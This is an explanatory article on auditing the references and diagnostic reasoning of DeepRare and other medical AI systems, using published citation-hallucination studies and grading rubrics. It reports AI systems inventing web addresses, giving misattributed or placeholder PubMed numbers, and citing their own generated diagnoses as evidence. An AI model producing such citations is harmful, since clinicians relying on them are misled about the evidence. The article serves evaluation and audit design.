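The program that removes dead links from DeepRare's final explanation performs only the first two steps in the table. It checks that each link has a valid scheme and host name, then sends the server a HEAD request, which asks for a page's status without its content. The program accepts status codes in the 200s, which mean success, and in the 300s, which mean the server is redirecting the visitor to another address. It counts a link as failed if the link is malformed, the server returns an error code in the 400s or 500s, or the server takes too long to reply.

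Because the program never downloads the page, it can't compare the page's title with the one in the reference, so it would accept a link to the wrong Orphanet page. It also accepts redirects, and many websites redirect requests for a missing page to their home page. Some websites display "page not found" with a code that means success. DOI links always redirect, so for them the code shows only that the DOI is registered, possibly to a different work.

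The check can also remove the link from a genuine reference, because some publishers block automated programs and some servers refuse HEAD requests even when the page opens normally in a browser. Automatic removal also hides from auditors how often the model invents addresses, and the claim that relied on a deleted link may stay in the explanation. The developers should keep a copy of each output from before the check.

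Many references in DeepRare's printed outputs have no link, so a link check can't test them. Only two of the 40 references in the five failed cases in the paper's supplement include a web address. Another ten, in the outputs for a kidney disease and for mitochondrial complex IV deficiency, give an Orphanet or OMIM number instead. Many of the rest are similar cases or suggestions from other tools. Zhao and colleagues may have trimmed some of these lists for print, but someone with only the printed versions would have to look up nearly every reference by hand.

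The physicians who reviewed DeepRare's references still found web addresses that did not exist. Zhao and colleagues explain that the system made up plausible addresses when it had no actual link to the literature, "leading to erroneous webpages". They do not state whether the automatic check had run on the outputs the physicians saw. The physicians almost certainly did their review before the earlier preprint of the paper appeared, because that preprint already reports the same ten physicians, 180 cases and 95.4% accuracy. It covers eight datasets. The later version adds a ninth, from a hospital in Hunan, but reprints the result and still describes the 180 cases as a sample from eight.

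There are at least two possible explanations for this. The developers may have added the check after the review, perhaps because of what the physicians found. If so, the current system should produce fewer dead links than the review suggests. Or the check may already have been running, and the invented addresses passed it because they redirected or returned an error page with a success code. The phrase "erroneous webpages" would also fit this second explanation. An auditor could tell which is right by running the check on the saved outputs from the review.

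Zhao and colleagues report two kinds of error, nonexistent addresses and irrelevant references, but not misattribution. A physician who followed a link to a sound page about the right disease would have had good reason to mark the reference as accurate, even if the entry described a different page. The 95.4% figure therefore can't be read as a measure of whether the references were the works named.

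### The hypophosphatasia output

The most peculiar reference list in the supplement belongs to the patient with hypophosphatasia, whom DeepRare wrongly diagnosed with primary Sjögren syndrome. It has four entries:

| Entry | PubMed number |
|---|---|
| Denpasar Declaration on Population and Development | 12345678 |
| Hospital volume and survival in advanced head and neck cancer | 23456789 |
| Multiple primary malignancies in head and neck cancer | 34567890 |
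| The effect of castration and oral estrogen therapy on psychological functions | 1234567 |

Nobody searching for evidence on Sjögren syndrome would arrive at four papers with numbers like these, which are the kind a person or a language model writes to fill a blank. Yet at least some of the works are real. PubMed number 23456789 belongs to *Hospital volume is associated with survival but not multimodality therapy* (2013), a study in the journal *Cancer* of Medicare patients with head and neck cancer, which matches the printed entry. The *Denpasar Declaration on Population and Development* (1994) is also real and takes up three pages in the Tokyo journal *Integration*.

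The list also shows signs of editing. According to its notes, the first entry appears "only because it was cited in the original list", and the second is there "solely to mirror original citations". A diagnostic system would have no reason to write this about its own references. Most likely, the model supplied placeholder numbers, and a person or another program later looked them up and added the titles that belong to them. The original list may have shown different titles, perhaps of plausible papers on autoimmune disease.

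The editing matters because it changes which fault the entry has. As printed, the second entry names a real work and gives the right number for it. Its only fault is that a study of cancer surgery and hospital volume has no bearing on the patient. If the original entry gave the same number under the title of a real paper on Sjögren syndrome, it was misattributed, and if that title was invented, it was fabricated. Readers can't tell which from the published version.

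Zhao and colleagues attribute irrelevant references to wrong diagnoses, which led the system to cite sources on the wrong disease. That can't be the cause here, because the papers are unrelated to Sjögren syndrome either. The printed reasoning contains no citation numbers, so the four references are not attached to any claim. DeepRare's link check would not have helped, because the entries have no web addresses, and a PubMed link built from the number 23456789 would open a working page.

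An audit team should save the raw output before anyone edits it and give reviewers that version. Running the system again is no substitute. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of references on neurocritical care, notes that the same prompt may produce different output each time, so nobody can exactly reproduce the references it examined.

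### From invented papers to wrong identifiers

Studies from 2024 mostly found references whose basic details were wrong. Aljamaan and Malki (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, gave six chatbots the same ten medical prompts and requested ten references for each. Google's Bard produced none, which left 500 references from the other five. The researchers scored each reference on six bibliographic details, including the title, and on relevance to the prompt's keywords, with higher scores meaning more hallucination. ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing averaged 11, Perplexity averaged 7, and Elicit and SciSpace, which are built to search the research literature, averaged 1. The title was wrong in 169 references (33.8%), and 308 (61.6%) were not relevant to the prompt.

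The score was useful for comparing chatbots and showed early on how much the choice of tool mattered. Searching the web was evidently not enough, since Bing did that and still scored as badly as ChatGPT 3.5. But the total combines marks for relevance with marks for the reference's details, which an auditor needs to check separately. A clinician who sees only the total can't tell whether a reference lost marks because it is a real paper on the wrong subject or an invented one on the right subject.

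In the same year, Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli asked three models to find the studies for 11 systematic reviews of shoulder problems. They counted a reference as hallucinated if it had two wrong details. 39.6% of the references from GPT-3.5 were hallucinated, compared with 28.6% from GPT-4 and 91.4% from Bard.

By 2026 the usual fault had become misattribution, where the PubMed number is valid but belongs to an entirely different article. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarizes a study in which Shin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 review articles on cardiology with web search switched on. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed and found faults in 11.5% of those from GPT-5.5, 29.2% of those from Claude and 29.6% of those from Gemini. Of the faulty references, 77% were misattributed and only 0.6% were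 pure fabrications.

If the three models produced similar numbers of references, about 1,900 of the 8,050 were faulty. About 1,450 of these were misattributed, and about 11 were fabricated, or roughly one in every 700 references produced. Someone who checked only whether each reference's number worked would have missed almost all of the misattributions.

The study counted numbers that led to the wrong article, which is a different fault from the one the summary describes as "real papers cited for claims they never actually made". In many of those cases, the intended article may support the claim.

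The 0.6% may also be somewhat too low. If the researchers classified references by the PubMed number, they would have counted an invented title with a real number as misattributed, whereas Topaz and colleagues would have called it fabricated. Other recent work suggests that fabrication persists. In *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, Shi compared six medical AI research systems and found hallucinated references at rates from 2.9% to 36.8%.

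The citation error rate did not differ significantly between topics with many publications and topics with few, and Yesil Science concludes from this that popular topics are as prone to errors as niche ones. However, the p-value was 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so a real difference is quite possible. A difference would matter for rare diseases, many of which have only a handful of papers. The study also tested review articles with about 30 references each, not diagnoses. A system such as DeepRare gives the model the addresses of the pages it has retrieved, so the model has less need to supply an identifier from memory and may misattribute less often, though this would need to be checked.

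The comparison with 2024 is rough because the models, tasks and definitions differ, but the change is large enough to affect how a team spends its time. When a third of titles were wrong, searching for the title found many of the faults. With the models in the 2026 study, the checker has to open the record behind every identifier and compare it with the reference, even when the reference looks ordinary.

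### Automating the comparison

Shin and colleagues also tested an automated checker on 270 references that experts had already judged. The checker used chain-of-verification, a method in which a language model works through a series of separate checking questions before it gives a verdict. It flagged 60 of the 62 faulty references (96.8% sensitivity), including every misattributed or fabricated one, and wrongly flagged about 3 of the 208 sound ones (98.6% specificity).

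The test set contained only 62 faulty references, so the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 89% to 99%. The test set also covered only one specialty. The test compared the checker with the experts' verdicts, not with people doing the same job at ordinary speed, so it did not directly test Yesil Science's claim that automated verification "can match human precision". The result is still very good, and probably better than a tired human assistant would achieve.

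The work such a checker saves depends on how common faulty references are. Suppose an audit covers 1,000 references and 230 are faulty, about the same share as in the test. At the reported rates, the checker would flag about 234 references, of which 223 would be faulty and 11 sound, and it would miss the other 7 faulty ones. If only 20 of the 1,000 were faulty, it would flag about 33, and 14 of those would be sound. In both cases, somebody has to check only the flagged references, not all 1,000.

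A short program can do much of this without a language model. It can fetch the PubMed record for each number and compare its title with the one in the reference list, which would find most misattributed articles. A language model is more useful for unclear cases, such as an abbreviated or translated title. Web pages, database entries and private patient records need separate checks because PubMed does not cover them. These sources make up a large share of DeepRare's references.

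A sensible approach is to run the software on every reference, then have one person check everything it flags and a random sample of the references it passed. If a sample of 100 contains no faults, the fault rate among all the passed references is probably below about 3%. If the sample contains several faults, the team should check the rest by hand before the clinicians start reading.

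## Judging whether a source supports the diagnosis

After a checker confirms that a reference is the work named, a clinician has to read it and judge whether it supports the explanation. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual test, a standard called "attributable to identified sources". The reviewer puts the words "according to this source" in front of the claim and asks whether the resulting sentence is correct. More formally, a claim *s* made at a given time is attributable to a set of passages *P* if an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". The time matters because a claim such as "no treatment exists" can stop being true.

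The standard allows some inference. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, an encyclopedia entry gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album. The entry never states his age, but it supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out because a reader can work this out from the dates.

An audit should mark whether a source is right separately from whether it supports the diagnosis. The physicians who reviewed DeepRare's references gave a single mark for being "both reliable and directly relevant" to the diagnosis, so the mark doesn't show whether a rejected reference was unreliable, off the subject or both.

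### Splitting the explanation into claims

In one example from DeepRare's supplement, a newborn with high ammonia had carbamoyl-phosphate synthetase 1 (CPS1) deficiency. DeepRare ranked ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency first and did not include CPS1 deficiency among its five suggestions. Both deficiencies are urea cycle disorders, inherited defects in the pathway that turns ammonia into urea.

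The explanation for OTC deficiency has three sentences, each with one citation at the end. A reviewer splits a sentence wherever one part could be true and another false. This gives eight claims:

| Claim | Check it against |
|---|---|
| OTC deficiency is a urea cycle disorder. | Reference 1 |
| Untreated, it leads to high ammonia, brain swelling and death in newborns. | Reference 1 |
| The patient had all three. | Patient's record |
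| Ammonia's toxic effects on the brain explain weak muscle tone and feeding difficulties. | Reference 2 |
| Such effects are a hallmark of urea cycle disorders. | Reference 2 |
| The patient had weak muscle tone and feeding difficulties. | Patient's record |
| Similar patients had high ammonia and died as newborns. | Reference 3 |
| Their cases support a diagnosis of OTC deficiency. | Reference 3 |

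Clinicians must check claims about the patient against the patient's record, because no published source can confirm them. Here the record does list all the findings. Clinicians need to take more care with claims that a finding is absent. For the patient with the CTCF disorder, DeepRare ranked CHARGE syndrome lower because of the "absence of choanal atresia" (a blockage at the back of the nose). The record lists only findings that were present, so it doesn't show whether anyone looked for the blockage.

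Each claim also has to make sense by itself. A reviewer can't check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who he was and when. Similarly, "supporting this diagnosis" has to become "supporting a diagnosis of OTC deficiency". Rewriting a claim can change its meaning, so reviewers should be able to see the original. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) describes an evaluation of computer-generated reports in which assessors saw each sentence in isolation but could open the whole report if they needed it.

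Judging each claim separately for 200 cases, at eight claims per case, would take 1,600 judgements for the top-ranked diagnosis alone, or about 53 hours at two minutes each. A language model can split the text into claims, as in the automated system SourceCheckup, but a person should check that it hasn't dropped or altered any.

Grading whole sentences takes less work. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) did this for answers from 45 systems to 36 general questions. Human judges working from scratch graded 6,742 pairs of sentences and cited passages, and marked about a quarter as partially supported. A partial grade on a whole sentence doesn't help a clinician much, because the unsupported part could be a minor detail or the reason for the diagnosis.

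Thakur and colleagues automatically graded sentences without citations as unsupported. In an audit, it is better to record "no citation" as its own category, because developers can fix a missing citation by finding a source, whereas a cited source that does not support the sentence may mean the claim is wrong.

### Four levels of support

Reviewers who disagree about a reference are often asking different questions about it. One may be satisfied that an article is about the right disease, while another wants it to explain why the patient has that disease and not a similar one. The audit form should separate these levels:

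| Level | Question | A source that reaches this level but no higher |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic | Is the source about this disease or finding? | A history of research into OTC deficiency |
| Contains the claim | Does it contain what the explanation cites it for? | A report on high ammonia in adults with late-onset OTC deficiency |
| Fits this patient | Does it apply to a patient of this age with these findings? | A series of newborns with OTC deficiency, high ammonia and brain swelling |
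| Favours this diagnosis | Does it give a reason to prefer this disease to its rivals? | A study of a test that separates OTC from CPS1 deficiency, if the patient's result points to OTC deficiency |

What a source must contain depends on the claim it is cited for. A source for "OTC deficiency is a urea cycle disorder" only has to state that fact. To support the claim that the disease fits the patient, a source has to describe patients like this one. Ranking OTC deficiency first implies that it is more likely than the other candidate diagnoses, so at least one reference should give a reason to prefer it.

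A finding favours one disease over another only if it is more common in the first. Newborns with severe OTC deficiency typically have high ammonia, but so do newborns with severe CPS1 deficiency. Ten excellent papers on high ammonia in OTC deficiency would therefore barely help a clinician tell the two diseases apart.

Read literally, the instruction to DeepRare's reviewers requires only the lowest level, although some of the physicians may have demanded more.

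### Grading each pair

The levels describe what kind of support a source gives. The reviewer also needs a grade for how much of the claim the source covers:

| Grade | Rule |
|---|---|
| Full | The source contains every part of the claim, and the reviewer can copy out the passage. |
| Partial | The source contains part of the claim, or makes the claim only about a broader group. |
| None | The source contains no part of the claim, even if it is on the topic. |
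| Contradicts | The source contains a statement that cannot be true if the claim is true. |

If a source supports one part of a claim and contradicts another, the reviewer should grade the source "contradicts" and consider splitting the claim further.

The first three grades are common in published work. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses them to evaluate a system that adds PubMed references to answers to biomedical questions, giving 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. Medical doctors graded a set of references under written rules. In an example from those rules, the claim is that fruits like apples are a rich source of vitamin C. An article that describes oranges, strawberries and kiwis as excellent sources gives partial support, and one that discusses the fibre in apples gives none. Even together they don't fully support the claim, because neither mentions vitamin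 C in apples.

Under the same rules, a source about a class of treatments gives at most partial support to a claim about one member. This is right for diagnoses, though it may seem pedantic to a specialist, because a source can be sound about a group of diseases while a claim about one of them is false. Most urea cycle disorders, for example, cause dangerous levels of ammonia in newborns, but arginase deficiency usually doesn't.

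The hardest decision is how much inference to allow. Wang and colleagues give the example of a claim that heart injury is common in critical COVID-19. To verify it, a reader may need to know that a raised level of the protein troponin indicates heart injury. A reasonable rule is to allow any step that a clinician in the field would make without looking it up, provided the reviewer writes the step down so that a second reviewer can object to it.

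The border between "partial" and "none" also needs a clear rule. Thakur and colleagues defined "no support" as a passage that is completely irrelevant and supports no part of the sentence. A passage on the right subject that doesn't contain the claim fits neither that definition nor the one for partial support. GPT-4o graded the same pairs as the human judges, but its instructions didn't mention irrelevance. The human judges graded 35% of the pairs as unsupported and GPT-4o only 18%. The border was evidently hard to judge, although the different wording is only one possible cause of the gap.

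The doctors in the MedCite study agreed fairly well. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.83 when they judged whether all of a claim's references together fully supported it. It was 0.66 when they graded each reference separately. The second task had three grades instead of two, which leaves more room for disagreement. Wang and colleagues note that experts may differ on how far a document partially supports a statement.

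An audit should grade each reference by itself as well as the group, because a group grade alone would hide some faults. In one of the study's examples, an answer cites two papers for the claim that trials in bladder cancer have shown that the drug avelumab can improve survival. The researchers rate the claim as fully supported, although one of the papers is about Merkel cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The other paper may well be enough to support the claim, but a clinician who opened only the skin cancer paper would be misled.

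"Contradicts" is probably the rarest grade. Wang and colleagues saw few citations that disproved a claim, and their scale has no grade for them. Without one, a paper that refutes the explanation gets the same grade as an irrelevant one. Researchers now give this distinction more attention. According to *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), finding citations that refute a claim was a main task in a 2025 evaluation of biomedical question answering.

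### Sources behind a paywall

The doctors in the MedCite study read only abstracts, so a paper counted as giving no support if its abstract didn't contain the claim. This rule is sensible for a system that itself searches abstracts, but in an audit of diagnoses it would penalize references unfairly, because case reports often give the important laboratory values in a table or the main text.

The team should first try to get the full paper through a library or from its authors. If that fails, the reviewer can grade the abstract "full" if it contains the whole claim or "contradicts" if it conflicts with the claim. Otherwise, the reviewer should record "not judged", since the rest of the paper might contain the missing part.

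The report should state how many references nobody could judge. Suppose 70 out of 100 references pass, 10 fail and 20 are behind a paywall. The share of all 100 that would pass is then between 70% and 90%. Leaving out the 20 would give 87.5%, which assumes they would pass at the same rate as the rest.

### Which diagnosis the source has to support

A reviewer deciding whether a source "supports the diagnosis" needs to know whether that means the AI's diagnosis or the confirmed one. For the patient with complex IV deficiency, DeepRare cited Orphanet and OMIM entries on methylmalonic acidemia. Those entries support DeepRare's diagnosis but not the confirmed one.

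A score can change substantially depending on whether references are judged against the system's diagnosis or the confirmed one. Suppose a system's references always describe its first diagnosis and no other disease. If that diagnosis is correct in 57% of cases, which is about DeepRare's average, the references score 100% against the system's diagnosis and 57% against the confirmed one, the same as the system's Recall@1.

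It is therefore better to check references against the AI's diagnosis than against the confirmed one, and the AI's diagnosis is also the only one a clinician has for a new patient. Checking them against the confirmed diagnosis shows whether they could have led a careful reader to the right disease. For example, a general article on urea cycle disorders might have led a reader from OTC deficiency to CPS1 deficiency.

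Zhao and colleagues are inconsistent about which diagnosis a reference had to support. Their instruction to the physicians refers to the model's final diagnosis, but they describe some of the rejected references as "unrelated to the true disease". Under the instruction, a reference that matched a wrong diagnosis should have passed. The review interface showed the patient's information, the model's diagnoses and the references, so a physician who wanted to judge references against the true disease would presumably have had to work out what it was.

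The 95.4% score suggests that the physicians mostly followed the instruction. On average, DeepRare's five suggestions all missed the confirmed diagnosis in about a third of cases, so the references could hardly have scored that high if the physicians had judged them strictly against the confirmed diagnosis. If a few physicians did judge them that way, they rejected some references that the instruction would have had them accept, which would make the score slightly too low.

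### Grading the references for OTC deficiency

The first three citation numbers in the CPS1 patient's output match the reference list, so a reviewer can grade those citations. Some later numbers don't match. For example, the list has 11 entries, but all three citations for the fifth-ranked diagnosis, propionic acidemia, have numbers above 11.

The table shows grades for the three OTC deficiency references, based on their descriptions in DeepRare's list. Under the lenient rule, a reference passes if it concerns OTC deficiency or a related disorder. Under the strict rule, it passes only if it fully supports the claims that cite it and isn't the output of a language model.

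| Reference | Lenient rule | Strict rule | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Article on transient high ammonia in newborns | Accept | Reject | Partial |
| 2. "LLM-generated diagnoses" naming OTC deficiency | Accept | Reject | None |
| 3. Similar case with propionic acidemia | Accept | Reject | Partial |

The same three references score 100% under one rule and 0% under the other, though neither reviewer has made a mistake. A published score therefore means little without the rule used to calculate it.

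Reference 1 is a real journal article. According to DeepRare's description, it stresses the need to distinguish urea cycle disorders from transient hyperammonemia, a temporary rise in ammonia that can affect newborns. This makes it relevant, and the full article might well contain the claims about OTC deficiency. If it does, a strict reviewer should raise the grade to full. But the article's main subject is transient hyperammonemia, another possible cause of the patient's high ammonia that is not among DeepRare's five suggestions, and it gives no evident reason to prefer OTC deficiency.

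Reference 3 describes a patient with high ammonia, weak muscle tone and neonatal death, so it supports the claim that a similar patient had these features. However, that patient had propionic acidemia, a defect in breaking down certain amino acids and fats. If the resemblance supports any diagnosis, it supports propionic acidemia, which was DeepRare's fifth choice. The same case also appears as reference 11, where it is cited for propionic acidemia. A reviewer who reads the entries separately could accept both without noticing that one patient is cited for two competing diagnoses.

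### References to the model's own output

Reference 2 is circular. It is a suggestion that a language model made without sources early in the process, and the coordinating model then cited it as support for OTC deficiency. It adds no information about the patient or the disease that the system didn't already have.

The prompts make this almost inevitable. The prompt for the tentative diagnosis lists language model output among the available evidence and tells the model to integrate and cite all the sources. The prompt for the final explanation invites the model to cite its earlier self-check as well, but forbids it to use "Judgement analysis" or "Disease Reflection" as a source type. A reference to the self-check could therefore appear under another label, and a reviewer could not easily recognize it.

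A generated diagnosis cited as a reference can't help clinicians choose between candidates if every candidate has one. Three of the 11 references in the CPS1 patient's list are generated diagnoses. They support OTC deficiency, methylmalonic acidemia and propionic acidemia, which are competing explanations of the same illness. Five of the 15 references in the list for the patient with the CTCF disorder are suggestions from a language model, one for each of the five ranked diagnoses, and all five diagnoses were wrong.

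Reviewers should grade such a reference as "none" and mark it as circular, even if it is entirely true. If the generated text contains a useful claim about the disease, the system should find a textbook or paper that supports it.

Output from the older diagnostic tools is harder to judge. PhenoBrain, for example, uses its own statistical methods, so its suggestion is a kind of second opinion, but a rather weak one. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, its first suggestion was correct in only about 27% of cases on average. PhenoBrain's output can support the claim that another tool suggested the disease. For a claim about the disease's symptoms, the reviewer should instead grade the database entry listed in the tool's output.

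### The missing test

Zhao and colleagues comment that a urine orotic acid test is often key to distinguishing CPS1 deficiency from OTC deficiency, and that the input didn't include it. The CPS1 enzyme uses ammonia to make carbamoyl phosphate, which the OTC enzyme then combines with ornithine. In OTC deficiency, carbamoyl phosphate builds up and the body turns some of it into orotic acid, which passes into the urine. Orotic acid stays normal or low in CPS1 deficiency because the body makes little carbamoyl phosphate.

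No reference could have made up for the missing test result. The best available source would have described the test and shown that either disease was still possible. When a reference doesn't favour the diagnosis, an auditor should therefore record whether the system chose a poor source or the patient's data couldn't settle the matter. Better retrieval would help only in the first case.

### Correct answers without support

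A system that gives correct answers may not have good evidence for them. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, using GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5. The models assessed the risk of bias in 97 randomized trials by answering standard questions, such as whether missing data could have affected the results. Specialists had already answered the same questions for a systematic review.

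For each answer, a search program selected the five most relevant 1,400-character passages from the trial report. GPT-5 then judged whether the passages supported the answer, contradicted it, did not contain the evidence, or were outside the scope of the question. It had to quote the text it based this judgment on. Only 60% to 65% of the answers were supported, depending on the model, and GPT-5 had the highest rate, 64.3%.

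The abstract contrasts this with 90% to 98% agreement with the specialists when similar answers, such as "yes" and "probably yes", are merged. The detailed results show lower agreement, about 78% to 83%, in two of the five areas of bias. There was still a large gap between agreement and support. On the overall risk of bias, GPT-5 agreed with the specialists in every case by the merged measure, but only about 63% of those judgements had support.

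The other 35% or so were not necessarily false or invented. The share of answers judged to be supported rose as the researchers gave the judge one, three and then five passages, so some of the missing evidence was probably elsewhere in the report. Some answers may also be correct because the report omits something, which no single passage can show. The 60% to 65% figure therefore probably underestimates how often the full reports supported the answers, unless GPT-5 graded too leniently, which is possible because it was grading its own work.

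The study didn't examine diagnoses or use clinicians as judges, so its percentages don't carry over to a system like DeepRare. But its finding that agreement with experts can coexist with poor documentation probably applies. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports something similar for GPT-5 on a 2024 examination for orthopaedic trainees. The model matched or outperformed senior trainees, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, including some for correct answers with otherwise sound reasoning.

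Support and accuracy are somewhat related, though. When Liang and colleagues reduced GPT-5's reasoning to the minimum, the share of answers with support fell from 65.5% to 55.9%, and agreement with the specialists fell from 89.5% to 77.7%.

The accuracy of answers and the support for their statements can also move in opposite directions. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, a small language model, Llama-3-8B, answered yes-or-no biomedical questions with a written explanation, and a search program then found three papers for each statement. Letting the model read relevant papers before it answered raised the share of correct answers from 71% to 83%, but the share of statements fully supported by their references fell from 59% to 49%. The researchers point out that a reference can support a statement that is wrong or irrelevant to the question. A program that searches for papers to match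 a finished sentence will often find some, even if the sentence doesn't belong in the answer.

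## Checking the reasoning between the evidence and the diagnosis

A diagnosis can be wrong even if every reference in its explanation supports the claim it is cited for. The reasoning in most explanations is that a disease causes certain findings, the patient has those findings, and so the patient probably has the disease. Sources can establish what the disease causes, and the patient's record shows which findings are present. But the conclusion also depends on how often other diseases cause the same findings and how common those diseases are.

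Suppose that among patients like this one, disease A is three times as common as disease B, and that both cause weak muscle tone in 90% of cases. Weak muscle tone then leaves the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of A. Suppose also that a blood test is abnormal in 5% of patients with A and 80% of those with B. If this patient's test is abnormal, the odds of A against B become:

3 × (5% ÷ 80%) ≈ 0.19

B is now about five times as likely as A. If an explanation supporting A cited three good papers on muscle tone but left out the blood test, it would still pass every check on its references.

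### Five checks on the argument

The reviewer should read the patient's record before the AI's explanation and write down the most important findings, with the diseases they suggest. The reviewer can then compare the explanation with this list to find omissions, which are hard to notice in a text that reads well. The table lists five checks, with faults that earlier sections described in DeepRare outputs.

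| Check | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Does the explanation report the findings correctly? | It counts the "absence of choanal atresia" against CHARGE syndrome, but the record lists only findings that were present. |
| Does it leave out anything important? | It cites a similar patient in support of OTC deficiency without mentioning that this patient had propionic acidemia. |
| Does it weight the findings sensibly? | It relies too heavily on a urine abnormality that was a secondary effect of the true disease. |
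| Does it rule out rival diagnoses? | It argues for OTC deficiency and never considers CPS1 deficiency, which the patient had. |
| Does the conclusion stay within the evidence? | It ranks a B12-responsive subtype first without a treatment trial or a genetic test. |

Omission is probably the most important of these faults to measure. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, used software to identify the medical concepts in clinical documents and in models' written reasoning about them. They defined coverage as the share of a document's concepts that also appeared in the reasoning. Models scored higher on cases with higher coverage. They also did better on those cases than on others when they answered without writing any reasoning, so part of the link must come from some documents being easier.

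The software also counts every concept equally, so an explanation that covers 19 of 20 findings could score well even if it leaves out the one that excludes the disease. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a study by Ismail and colleagues in which clinicians wrote 184 criteria for five difficult scenarios and weighted them by importance. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. An auditor should therefore mark the few decisive findings in each record and score those separately.

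The same review gives evidence on overreach. Du and colleagues labelled statements in 1,200 clinical documents on a five-level scale of certainty, and found that models kept the original level less than half the time. Some models stated a "possible" finding as definite, and others hedged a certain one. A reviewer can check for this by underlining words such as "possible" and "consistent with" in the record and looking for them in the explanation.

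Reviewers also need to know how strict to be about each inference. In a second paper, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (2026), Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo propose that a clinician should be able to defend each step on the evidence available at that point. The step doesn't have to follow with logical certainty, which diagnosis rarely allows. On their five-point scale for validity, reasoning scores 3 if it has one or two questionable inferences but the main conclusion still holds, and 2 if important conclusions don't follow from the evidence. Coherence, efficiency and completeness are scored separately. A valid route to the diagnosis earns credit even if it differs from the expert's. The team has not yet tested whether raters agree when they use the rubric.

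### R-IDEA

The instrument researchers have used most often for this purpose comes from medical education. Teachers developed IDEA, and later a revised version called R-IDEA, to grade the reasoning that trainees write in admission notes. R-IDEA gives up to 4 points for an interpretive summary of the case and up to 2 each for the differential diagnosis (the list of possible diseases), the explanation of the leading diagnosis, and the discussion of alternatives. A score of at least 6 out of 10 is usually considered high quality. Jiang and colleagues report that agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect, was 0.84 for R-IDEA and 0.53 to 0.64 for the parts of the original IDEA.

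Researchers were applying the score to language models by 2024. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), two physicians used it to rate 80 responses, one for each of four stages in 20 teaching cases. *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, from the same year, gives a median of 7.0 for residents, 7.5 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for a version of GPT-4 with extra training. Each version of the model received only ten scores, but the model was evidently already as good as residents at writing notes that score well.

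Two years later, the scores had risen close to the maximum. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex blood cancer cases. The models had to request test results one at a time, over three rounds, before committing to a diagnosis and a treatment. A language model then used an adapted R-IDEA to score 1,008 pieces of reasoning from 17 of the models. The mean score was 8.2, and 91% scored 6 or more. Yet the best of the 32 models reached an overall accuracy of only 68%.

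In the last round, the models requested just 26% of the available information, often leaving the genetic results unread. R-IDEA has no item for this. A model that stops looking too early can still write a clear summary of what it has, list some alternatives and explain its choice. The score for the differential diagnosis shows the problem well: the reasoning earned 89% of the available R-IDEA points, but when the researchers compared the models' differential reasoning with the expected answers, the average was 44%. (The 44% covers all 32 models, so the comparison is rough.)

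The abstract describes the reasoning scores as "decorrelated from accuracy", which is stronger than the results allow. Across the 17 models, the correlation was 0.56, so models with better reasoning scores did tend to be more accurate. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Because the correlation compares different models, it doesn't show whether one system's well-argued diagnoses are right more often than its badly argued ones, which clinicians at a hospital using that system would want to know.

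### MedR-Bench

R-IDEA grades an explanation as a whole, whereas MedR-Bench, introduced in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025), grades it step by step. The benchmark has 1,453 cases, 656 of them on rare diseases, and takes its reference reasoning from published case reports. An automated evaluator that searches the web for medical sources produces three scores. Efficiency is the share of steps that contribute something rather than repeating earlier steps or going off topic. Factuality is the share of steps that are correct, and completeness is the share of the reference reasoning that the model covers.

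Suppose a model writes ten reasoning steps, of which two repeat earlier steps and one is false. The case report's argument has five steps, and the model covers three of them. The model's reasoning then scores 80% for efficiency, about 90% for factuality and 60% for completeness.

The test covered five reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Nearly 90% of their steps were correct, but they often left out critical steps. A single wrong step can also make an argument fail. If errors were independent and each step had a 90% chance of being correct, an eight-step explanation would be free of errors only 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

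Completeness is the most useful of the three scores for an audit and also the hardest to interpret. The physicians who write a case report already know the diagnosis, so their account tends to be tidier than the reasoning that led to it. A model that reaches the same diagnosis by another sound route may lose points. Scoring would be fairer if two specialists agreed beforehand on the steps any sound argument must contain, and only those steps counted.

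### VeriDx

*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) sets such requirements for each disease instead of each case. In Cao and Chen's view, anyone who proposes a diagnosis takes on obligations. For example, a model that suggests pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) should address the imaging evidence and other causes of breathlessness. They used 2,563 guidelines and reference documents to build profiles of respiratory diseases, and physicians reviewed the profiles. Each profile lists the disease's core features, findings for and against it, diseases that mimic it, information that may be missing, critical tests, and the conditions for settling on the diagnosis.

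Software extracts the diagnoses, evidence and planned tests from a model's output and marks each obligation as satisfied, unresolved or violated. It looks for six kinds of violation: missing critical tests, unresolved mimics, ignored contradictions, unsupported claims, premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early) and unsafe implications for treatment. If the record doesn't mention a finding, the software treats it as unresolved rather than absent. This rule would have prevented the mistake about choanal atresia.

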